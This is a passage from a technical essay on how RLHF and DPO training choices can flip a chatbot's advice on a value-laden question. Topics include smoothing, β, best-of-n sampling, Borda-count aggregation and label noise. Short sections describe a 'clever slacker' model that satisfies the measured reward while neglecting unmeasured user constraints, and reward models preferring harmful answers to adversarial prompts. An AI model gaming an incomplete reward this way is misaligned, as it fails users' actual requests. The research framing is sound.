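With a smoothing rate of 5%, no fitted preference can exceed 0.95, and a recorded rate of 0.98 becomes 0.932. In the brother's case, raising the recorded rate for A over C from 0.9801 to 0.9999 would raise the prediction for A over B from 0.50 to only 0.58. Without smoothing, it would rise to 0.995. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also recommends smoothing, because it found that reward models can overfit data with strong preferences.

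Smoothing has the same effect whether a difference in the counts is real or due to luck. If raters really chose the insult over B once in 50 comparisons but over A only once in 10,000, the Bradley-Terry prediction of 0.995 would be right and the smoothed prediction of 0.58 would be badly wrong. Smoothing also makes the model underestimate how firmly people reject the insult, so Xu and Kankanhalli suggest keeping strong preferences in models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and weakening them in general-purpose models.

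*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports another drawback of conservative DPO, which fitted the data distribution accurately but gave the highest probability to an output with a low reward. The paper's alternative uses graded labels to scale down the training signal from pairs where neither response is strongly preferred, and leaves the signal from strong preferences almost unchanged. This avoids the low-reward outputs but does little about the instability described here.

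Some corrections for noisy labels would make the instability worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust form of DPO that subtracts the expected contribution of wrong labels, whereas smoothing adds a reversed loss. It gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real noise rates. If a developer assumed 5% noise, any recorded preference of 0.95 or more would be corrected to at least 1, and the best-fitting reward gap would again be infinite. An infinite gap may be sensible if nearly all choices of the insult are mistakes, but it leaves the model with no stable basis for comparing A and B through C.

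Identity preference optimisation (IPO), reviewed in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), avoids infinite reward gaps by using a different loss function. It trains the policy towards a fixed, finite gap for each recorded choice. When raters choose A over C with probability p, the gap that fits best is p − 0.5, so a move from 0.9801 to 0.9999 changes the gap by 0.02 instead of 5.3. The survey cites an artificial experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. Like smoothing, IPO has the drawback of treating a 98% preference and a 99.99% preference as nearly the same.

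### Asking for longer rankings

Xu and Kankanhalli also propose asking people to rank three or more answers at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to such rankings by treating each one as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all remaining answers.

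With the original scores of 2.0, 1.8 and −2.0, the chance of picking A first is 0.54, and the chance of then picking B over C is 0.98. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of about 0.53. With only two answers, the calculation reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the region with a slope above M is smaller for longer rankings than for pairs. Its area for longer rankings is b²/(6aM²), where a is greater than 1, b is between 0 and 1, and both depend on the answers' scores. When M is 10, the area is always less than 0.0017, compared with 0.0032 for pairs. Ranking more answers raises a and lowers b, which shrinks the region further. They infer that longer rankings make preference models more robust.

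However, a smaller area for rankings does not mean that the prediction about A and B is more stable, because the two areas measure different things. For pairs, the area covers combinations of two preferences, A over C and B over C, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1, and the output is the preference for A over B. For rankings, the area covers the probabilities of two complete orders that differ only in their last two places, such as C-A-B and C-B-A. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so half of the combinations in the unit square are impossible. The output is the probability of one complete order. When there are many answers to rank, any single order is improbable, and its probability has little room to change.

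The Plackett-Luce model gives the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model for the probability that A ranks above B. If it learned a probability of 0.9999 for A over C and 0.98 for B over C, it would also predict 0.995 for A over B.

Longer rankings could help for a simpler reason. A rater who ranks all three answers has to place A above or below B, which supplies the missing comparison. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that longer rankings cost more to collect. Developers could get the same information by asking raters to compare A and B directly.

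Measuring a preference directly also takes far fewer comparisons than inferring it through a third answer. The typical error in a reward gap estimated from n comparisons is roughly 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), where p is the preference probability. If A and B are tied and each beats C 98% of the time, 100 comparisons of each with C leave an error of about 1.0 in the gap between A and B. The predicted probability that A beats B could easily fall between 0.27 and 0.73. With 100 direct comparisons, the error is 0.2 and the prediction would usually fall between 0.45 and 0.55. Matching that precision through C would take about 2,550 comparisons for each answer.

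Even that many would not help if no single set of scores fit people's choices. Raters might prefer A to C and C to B, yet prefer B to A. Xu and Kankanhalli exclude such cycles from their analysis, and only a direct comparison of A and B would reveal one.

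## Why near-equal rewards can flip a model's answer

If a reward model gives almost equal scores to reporting the brother and speaking to him privately, a small change in either score can reverse their ranking. How much the chatbot's advice then changes depends on how training turns rewards into behaviour.

### Dividing the reward gap by β

The rule follows from the exact solution given earlier, for which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a full proof. Dividing the solution for A by the solution for B cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

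ln[π(A)/π(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r_A − r_B)/β

The left side is the log-odds of A against B in the chatbot's answers. The first term on the right is the log-odds before reward training, which the rewards cannot affect. So if the reward gap changes by some amount, the log-odds change by that amount divided by β.

If A and B are the only possible answers and p is the probability of A, then p changes with the reward gap at a rate of p(1 − p)/β. This rate is highest when A and B are equally likely, where it equals 1/(4β). The table shows the effect of moving the gap from −0.1 to +0.1 when the reference policy gives A and B equally often.

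| β | Probability of A at a gap of −0.1 | Probability of A at a gap of +0.1 | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 73% | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 88% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 25 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, these two gaps mean that 47.5% and 52.5% of raters choose A. When β is 1, the chatbot chooses A at the same rates. When β is 0.05, the five-point difference among raters becomes a 76-point difference in how often the chatbot chooses A.

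A smaller β therefore exaggerates any majority among the raters. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) compares this effect to majority voting, which removes noise when raters differ only because of random error. On a question about values, majority voting also hides real disagreement.

A real chatbot can recommend reporting the brother in many wordings. If a change in the reward model adds the same amount to the score of each wording, the rule still holds for all of them together, because training multiplies each wording's probability by the same extra factor.

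### When the reference policy already leans one way

An uneven reference policy moves the point at which the answer flips. Suppose it gives A nine times as often as B. The log-odds of A over B before reward training are 2.2, and A and B become equally likely when the reward gap is −2.2β. At β = 1, the chatbot favours B only if more than 90% of raters do. At β = 0.5 the threshold is 75%, and at β = 0.05 it is about 53%.

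With this reference policy and β at 0.05, moving the reward gap from −0.1 to +0.1 raises the probability of A from 55% to 99%, so A stays the more likely answer. Moving the gap from −0.2 to 0 raises that probability from 14% to 90%, which reverses the advice even though the reward model never scores A above B.

A very lopsided reference policy can outweigh a clear majority of raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for two answers that, at β = 1, multiplies each answer's reference probability by its preference probability. If the reference policy favours A by 99 to 1 and 90% of raters prefer B, the trained chatbot gives B only 8% of the time, and a small change in the reward gap would hardly alter that.

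Reducing β weakens this protection. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the original model. The flip point moves towards an exact tie in reward, and the change around it becomes steeper.

Developers can also set the steepness and the flip point separately. *Diverse Preference Learning* splits the usual penalty into a bonus for varied answers and a penalty for answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. The weight on the bonus sets the steepness, and the weight on the new penalty sets the reward gap at which the answer flips.

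### Choosing only the top answer

These calculations assume that the chatbot picks its answers at random according to its policy. If it always gives the most likely answer instead, a shift in A's probability from 45% to 55% makes it switch from never giving A to always giving it. β no longer makes the change gradual, although it still affects where the flip occurs.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without further training of the language model. The system draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, however small its lead. If A and B are equally likely and A scores slightly higher, the system returns B only when all n samples are B. With four samples, a tiny change in reward that moves A from just behind B to just ahead raises the chance of returning A from 6% to 94%. With 16 samples, the chance rises from almost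 zero to almost one.

Best-of-n can return only answers that the reference policy produces. If answer B has the higher reward but the policy produces it 1% of the time, B appears in only about 15% of batches of 16 samples.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 samples. If the reference policy chooses equally often between only two answers, the divergence is just 0.69, even though best-of-n sampling then gives the same answer nearly every time. A modest divergence therefore does not rule out a complete reversal on a particular question.

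Despite this abruptness, best-of-n performs well by the usual standards. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that it achieves almost the best possible trade-off between how often a policy's answers beat the reference policy's and how far the policy diverges from the reference. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes a softer version with a temperature setting that moves it gradually between the reference policy and ordinary best-of-n.

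### Jumps at exact ties

Training with no penalty is also all-or-nothing, because its optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026). In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu examines what this implies when a model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each possible next token has an optimal value, which is the total discounted reward from choosing it and then continuing as well as possible.

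These values change smoothly with the reward. Suppose no reward changes by more than ε, and let D be the largest resulting change in any optimal value. A token's value is its immediate reward, which changes by at most ε, plus the discounted value of what follows, which changes by at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to the limit given earlier, D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

The set of best choices can change abruptly. If A and B tie, both belong to the set, but adding 0.001 to B's reward removes A, and a chatbot that had settled on A would have to switch to B. Xu shows that a sufficiently small change can remove a tied choice from the set but cannot add a clearly worse one.

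Splitting answers evenly between tied options doesn't prevent the jump. If m options tie and one gains a tiny advantage, the best policy moves all its probability to that option, which shifts (m − 1)/m of the total. That is half for two options, A and B, and six-sevenths for the seven colours of the rainbow.

Xu proves by working backwards that a tiny change in reward can always break a tie. He raises the optimal value of one tied choice by ε, then solves for the rewards that would produce the new values. These rewards differ from the originals by at most (1 + γ)ε, so choosing a small enough ε makes the difference as small as one likes. Some small changes leave the tie in place, such as adding the same amount to both A and B.

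Xu proves that the best policy changes continuously with the rewards if there is a single best choice under the current rewards and under all nearby ones. Since a language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, its best choice then stays the same until another token becomes equally valuable. This cannot happen while the best token's lead in value exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest change in any reward and γ is the discount factor.

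Exact ties are common when a computer checks the result, because every correct answer gets the same reward. Reward models give finely graded scores, so A and B would rarely tie exactly. The best answer can still change if the gap between their rewards shifts by more than its original size.

### Tie-breakers and clever slackers

Developers can use this sensitivity deliberately. If training rewards only correctness, a correct answer in ordinary prose earns the same reward as one in a structured format. Xu points out that a small bonus for the structured format makes it the single best choice, so the model may switch to it abruptly.

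A penalty on length works in the same way. Xu cites an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, who gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token the answer was over or under a target length. At that rate, an answer 1,000 tokens too long would lose 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for being correct. The models learned to follow the target while still solving problems well.

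Xu calls a model a "clever slacker" if it does well on everything the reward measures and neglects the rest. Suppose a user asks for advice about his brother in under 100 words, but training rewards only legal accuracy. A long answer and a short one may then earn the same reward. A model that gives the long one is optimal by the training reward but not by the developer's full aims. Xu proves that this happens whenever some answer is among the best by the training reward and does better than the model's usual behaviour on the aims that the reward leaves out.

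As an example, he cites tests by Fu and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Training it to reason raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of answers that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. This result is consistent with an incomplete reward, but it does not show that a small change in reward has a large effect, because nobody compared two slightly different rewards.

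### Restoring continuity with entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is zero when the model always picks the same option and highest when all options are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds α times the entropy to the objective, so the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(value/α). For a single decision, this is the same as the penalised solution with a uniform reference policy and α in place of β.

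Xu proves that this removes the jumps. If no reward changes by more than ε, the probability of any set of next tokens changes by at most

ε / [2α(1 − γ)]

The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from the optimal values, and 1/(2α) comes from converting those values into probabilities. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) contains a similar result for games with very many players, in which the temperature also affects only the conversion. Entropy therefore smooths the choice between options without making their values less sensitive.

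For a single choice, γ is 0 and the limit agrees with the slope derived above. Raising A's reward by ε and lowering B's by ε changes the gap by 2ε. Multiplying this by the steepest slope, 1/(4α), gives a limit of ε/(2α). With ε at 0.1 and α at 0.5, the limit is 10 percentage points, and the actual change in the first table is just under that. With α at 0.05, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't change by more than that. A map from rewards to behaviour can therefore be continuous but not usefully stable.

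More entropy also makes the model give worse answers more often. The loss in reward is of the order of α times the logarithm of the number of choices, as *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) notes for systems of several agents. With the original scores of 2.0 for reporting the brother, 1.8 for speaking to him and −2.0 for insulting him, raising α from 1 to 2 halves the steepest slope between A and B but raises the probability of the insult from 1% to nearly 7%. Xu warns that answers may also become less decisive and that the model may produce more flawed or fabricated content.

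*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that the usual entropy bonus brought little or no improvement in training language models. The researchers attribute this to the enormous number of possible responses, of which very few are good. In a simpler test problem, the bonus helped when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions but not when there were fewer than five. These results concern performance, so they don't show whether the bonus made models less sensitive to changes in reward.

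A penalty for departing from the reference policy helps keep the model from producing nonsense, because the reference policy already gives most nonsense a very low probability. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker. When answers have exactly equal rewards, the best policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy, whatever the strength of the penalty, β.

### Steep slopes in practice

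One objection is that real training does not meet the conditions for a jump, because it usually includes a penalty and it stops before reaching the exact optimum. With any positive penalty weight β, the best policy changes continuously with the reward, so a true discontinuity should not occur.

A model's answer can change so steeply with the reward gap that users couldn't tell the change from a sudden flip. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, a change of only 4β in the reward gap raises the probability of A from 12% to 88%. If β is 0.001, that change is 0.004, which is equivalent to the share of raters favouring A rising from 49.95% to 50.05%.

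Recent experiments use penalties this weak. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) set β to 0.001 instead of 0.04, the original default for the GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) algorithm. The smaller value gave slightly better results on three of four measures and made training more stable. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) also reports the best results at 0.001, but warns that the policy can collapse if β is too small.

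Some researchers drop the penalty. *AGPO* (2026) compared penalty weights (β) of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on mathematics problems and found 0 best in practice, although performance declined in very long training runs. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty could easily make training collapse, but a β of only 0.0001 prevented this.

All four experiments used tasks with checkable answers, so they don't establish which value of β developers use for moral advice. Comparing β across systems also requires knowing the scale of the rewards. GRPO rescales rewards for each prompt by subtracting the average reward of a group of answers and dividing by the standard deviation of that group's rewards.

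This rescaling can magnify a near tie. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four As, three Bs and one insult, with the original scores. After rescaling, each A gets 0.44, each B gets 0.29 and the insult gets −2.64, so most of the training signal discourages the insult. Once the insult has disappeared, in a group of four As and four Bs, each A gets +1 and each B gets −1. These values would be almost the same if the original gap between A and B were 0.002 instead of 0.2.

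When a training algorithm doesn't divide rewards by their spread, a small gap between them offers some protection against a flip, because training on nearly equal rewards is slow. Razin and colleagues saw this slowdown when they compressed a reward model's scores. They used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others but does not do this rescaling.

The length of training matters too. In a simplified model of training on noisy rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows the penalty pulling the log-odds back towards the reference policy at a rate of β times the distance they have moved. Suppose the reward pushes them the other way at a constant rate equal to the reward gap. After time t, the log-odds have moved by

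(reward gap/β) × (1 − exp(−βt))

With a reward gap of 0.1 and an even reference policy, the probability of answer A reaches 69% after 10 units of training time if β is 0.05, and 73% if β is 0.001. After 100 units, the probabilities are 88% and 99.99%. Early in training, the result depends mainly on the reward gap and the training time. β becomes important only once the policy has moved far enough from the reference for the penalty to slow further change.

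This may be why removing the penalty sometimes makes little difference. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO's average accuracy was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. But average accuracy could stay almost the same even if the answers to a few near ties reversed.

### Training on slightly different rewards

The most direct test is to train two models on nearly identical rewards and compare their behaviour. Xu describes such an experiment on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Training combined separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality, with a β of 0.001 and rewards rescaled within groups of eight answers. Two training runs differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model, but the resulting models performed quite differently on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks.

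The result is consistent with the theory but does not show that near ties caused the difference. Xu doesn't say how far the modification moved the safety scores or whether the benchmark questions involved near ties. He reports that training with a second software framework gave comparable results, but he gives no figures for how much performance varies between runs with identical rewards. He acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical testing.

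Variation between training runs can be large. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three random seeds for each. It then measured how much the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning. The results were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with the faithfulness reward. The variation between runs exceeded the difference between the two rewards, so comparing one run of each could have been misleading.

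Xu's theory may explain this variation. Training uses random samples, and their noise acts like a series of small changes in reward. This noise could change which of two answers with nearly equal rewards the model prefers, even if the reward model stays the same. A better test would therefore be to train several models with different random seeds on each version of the reward, and check whether changing the reward reverses more of these preferences than changing the seed does.

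### Reconciling near ties with strong preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli find instability where preferences are strong, while *The Policy Cliff*, by a different Xu, finds it where options tie. The two accounts are compatible because they describe different comparisons. In the brother's case, A and B are both strongly preferred to the insult (C) but nearly tied with each other.

Xu and Kankanhalli's general formula for the slope is a product of two factors. For the Bradley-Terry model, it becomes

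p_AB(1 − p_AB) × 1/[p_AC(1 − p_AC)]

where p_AB is the inferred probability of choosing A over B, and p_AC is the learned probability of choosing A over C. The first factor is largest when A and B are tied. The second is largest when the preference between A and C is very strong. With p_AC at 0.98, a tie between A and B gives the slope of about 12.8 found earlier. If p_AB were 0.99 instead, the slope would be only 0.5, despite the same strong preference over C.

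Reward training then divides the reward gap by β. Suppose the reward model predicts that raters choose each of A and B over the insult 98% of the time, and retraining raises the figure for A to 98.2%. The reward gap between A and B goes from 0 to 0.107, so the model now predicts that 52.7% of raters would choose A over B. With an even reference policy and β at 0.05, the chatbot goes from recommending A half the time to 90% of the time. Its avoidance of the insult hardly changes, because dividing a reward gap of about 4 by 0.05 already leaves the insult with almost no probability.

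## When the people giving feedback disagree

Raters are likely to split over the brother's tax fraud. Some will put the law first and prefer answer A (report him), while others will put family first and prefer answer B (speak to him privately). Each answer gets a single score that has to represent all the raters, so if the two groups are about the same size, the scores will be nearly equal, no matter how sure each rater is.

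If 52% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.52/0.48), or +0.08. If 48% do, the gap is −0.08. With β at 0.05 and a reference policy that favours neither answer, the chatbot recommends A 83% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second. At β = 1, it would match the raters' shares, recommending A 52% and 48% of the time.

The majority preference in the feedback can change without anyone changing their mind, because the developer may have recruited different people. If 52% of a population favours A, a random panel of 100 still has a 31% chance of containing a majority for B. Reducing that chance to 2.5% would take a panel of about 2,400. Since few pairs of answers have more than one rater, developers may not know which answer the majority prefers when a question is close.

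### From a slim majority to near-unanimity

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* introduced the term "preference collapse" for when training makes a model virtually ignore the minority's preferences. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, a 51% majority is enough to cause complete collapse.

With a penalty, the collapse can be partial. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer, the chatbot's odds of answering A equal the raters' odds of preferring A, raised to the power 1/β.

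| Raters who prefer A | Chatbot picks A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

This happens even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly, so collecting more comparisons would not prevent it. The paper cites a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often assign the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

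A lopsided reference policy can also cause collapse, and most of the paper's analysis concerns this cause. The researchers sampled pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference policy gave nearly all the probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to shrink as the text gets longer. However, these figures compare only two texts at a time. A chatbot can word the advice to report a brother in many ways, and one wording may be far less likely than another even if the chatbot is about equally likely to advise for or against reporting him.

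Their remedy replaces the penalty with an entropy bonus, weighted so that the best policy matches the reward model's preference probabilities exactly. Applying this bonus directly damaged the models' language. OPT-1.3B's perplexity (lower for more natural text) was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training, and one sample answer from Llama repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times. A modified version applies the bonus only to texts that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. It reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

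It isn't obvious that a chatbot should give each answer as often as raters favour it, even on questions of values. Doing so preserves the minority's view across its conversations as a whole, but each user gets only one answer, so two people in the same situation could ask the same question and get opposite advice by chance.

### How pooled comparisons rank answers

A reward model's input doesn't show whether a vote came from someone who puts the law first or someone who puts family first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning that it affects raters' choices but is missing from the input. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the others.

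The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the model's predicted wins for an answer, added up over all its opponents, equal the wins that raters gave it. An answer with more wins overall must therefore have a higher score. The result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the model can give any answer any score.

The Borda count can disagree with average welfare. Suppose there is a third defensible answer, D, which advises the user to stay out of it. Suppose also that 55% of raters put the law first and rank the answers A, B, D, while 45% put family first and rank them B, D, A. The table gives each answer an invented value for each group, on a common scale.

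| | A: report him | B: speak to him privately | D: stay out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to law-first raters (55%) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Value to family-first raters (45%) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average value | 6.85 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| Average share of votes won | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 |

A has the highest average value, and 55% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B wins every vote against D, which lifts its average share of the vote above A's. With A's fitted score set to 0, B's is 0.53 and D's is −0.99. The model therefore predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, but only 45% do.

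If the developer had compared only A and B, A's reward would have been 0.20 higher than B's. With β at 0.05 and a reference policy that favours neither answer, the chatbot would then recommend A 98% of the time. Including D in the comparisons makes it choose B over A almost every time. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore reverse the advice, even when no rater changes their mind.

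Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example and prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The table shows why. If family-first raters valued A at −10 instead of 3, they would make the same choices, but A's average value would fall to 1.0 and B would have the highest average.

The two rankings agree under some conditions, for example when people's valuations vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer. That is plausible for random mistakes but less plausible for a value-laden question, because people may differ much more about reporting a brother than about speaking to him.

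The Borda count also tends to give strong feelings less weight than an average of values would. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms low-income students a great deal. But the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

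Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. If the law-first raters pretended to prefer D to B, B's average share would fall to 0.45, D's would rise to 0.50, and A would come first with 0.55.

### Changing who gives the feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much a model changes when different people rate its training data. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Each response had about three raters on average, whose ratings differed in 85% of cases.

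Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, repeating this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They also varied how they combined conflicting ratings and how many points the rating scale had.

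| Change in the training data | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | Toxicity | −0.044 |

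Replacing one group of raters with another changed the scores by only three to five percentage points. The method of handling disagreement affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, but taking a majority vote reduced it less. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per response, which suggests that the majority vote did worse mainly because it discarded the minority's views, rather than because it left less data. Training only on unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by just 0.039, although this also removed most of the data.

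These results are weak evidence about moral advice. Toxicity and emotional awareness are largely matters of tone, and Ali and colleagues did not measure whether the models took different sides on ethical questions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may be closer to one group's judgments than another's. An average difference of 0.05 could also include a few complete reversals.

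Raters from the same group often disagreed too. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, toxicity ratings scored between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group. A person's politics, gender or ethnicity is therefore only a limited guide to how they will rate a response.

Other research examines whose opinions finished reward models reflect. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 opinion-survey questions. Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

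The overall match depended mostly on the reward model. On a second dataset, of people's feedback on conversations with chatbots, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the best-matched groups were largely the same across reward models. In the survey data, the models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and the best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. The rankings were most consistent for income groups (0.91) and much less consistent for ethnic groups (0.3).

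This pattern could come from the raters or from the language models that developers built the reward models on. Elle argues that reward models that rank answers identically will train identical chatbots. That holds for a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer, but with a fixed β, the sizes of the reward gaps also matter.

Neither study tested a shift of a few percentage points in the make-up of the panel, which is the change that matters most for a near tie. Ali and colleagues compared whole groups with each other, and Elle did not retrain any models.

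### Moral disagreement and labelling error

A rater who misreads the question and a rater who puts family first may both vote for B. The two votes look the same in the data, but a developer would want to correct the first and has no obvious reason to correct the second. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two kinds of vote, because careless mistakes should vary from one occasion to the next while moral views should mostly persist.

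Random mistakes weaken a majority without reversing it. If a share p of raters prefers A and each label flips with probability ε, the recorded share is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If 20% of labels are flipped, a 98% majority falls to 79% and a 52% majority falls to 51.2%. Both would stay above half at any flip rate below 50%.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a stronger result for DPO and several related methods. If the examples are well separated and plentiful, a trained model picks the correct answer in nearly every new case despite the flipped labels. Training can tolerate a flip rate that approaches 50% as the dataset grows. This tolerance matters in practice because popular datasets such as HH-RLHF have error rates above 25%, according to research they cite.

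"Well separated" here means that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example are far apart. When the representations are closer together, training needs much more data to keep the error low. Similarly, a near tie among raters means that more raters are needed to identify the majority. Detecting a 52% majority with a 2.5% risk of error took about 2,400 raters, and detecting the 51.2% majority left after random flips would take about 6,700.

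Im and Li also analyse uncertainty, where raters choose more randomly when two answers have similar rewards, and reach much the same conclusion. Both versions assume that everyone's choices reflect a single true reward, so neither describes people who are sure of their answers and disagree.

Errors that favour the same answer are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose 52% of raters prefer A, but one in twenty of those raters picks B by mistake because B is longer and looks more thorough. A's recorded share falls to 49.4%. With β at 0.05 and a reference policy that favours neither answer, the chatbot then recommends A 38% of the time instead of 83%.

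Some evidence suggests that even random noise does considerable harm. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that raising the share of flipped labels by 10% can lower a model's win rate by 30%. The win rate is how often people or other models prefer the model's answers to a rival's. Im and Li's theorem concerns whether the model can tell which of two answers is correct, and a model could still do that while noise made its own answers worse.

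Xu and colleagues propose a loss function that estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison. The estimate depends on the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are to the language model, and the reward gap between them. At an estimate of 50%, the comparison has no effect on training. Above that, training can push towards the answer that the rater rejected.

This makes sense if the unusual votes are mistakes, and Xu and colleagues assume that noise usually comes from outside influences such as distraction. On a value-laden question, the same correction could exaggerate the majority. Suppose 52% of raters sincerely prefer A and 48% B, but the method estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong. The share preferring A that best fits the data is then (0.52 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or 53.3%. At β = 0.05, this raises the chatbot's probability of recommending A from 83% to 94%. If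 the method instead estimated that 50% of the labels were wrong, the votes would have no effect and the chatbot would follow the reference policy.

### Training for more than one view

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own response to hidden context is a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that raters choose A over B with probability

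Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so this model can represent two opposed camps differently from general indifference. It cannot do so from comparisons of A and B alone, however. A difference in means of 0.05 with a combined spread of 1 predicts a 52% majority, and so does a difference of 0.5 with a combined spread of 10. Only comparisons with other answers can separate the two.

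They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. When they trained on both kinds of judgement without labelling which was which, the observed text explained 53% of the variation in predicted values, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower percentage indicated that the method had detected the mixture.

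They then tried prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did so in 32% of cases when they compared average scores, but in only 13% when they compared first percentiles, which are near the bottom of the range. It judged helpfulness correctly 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

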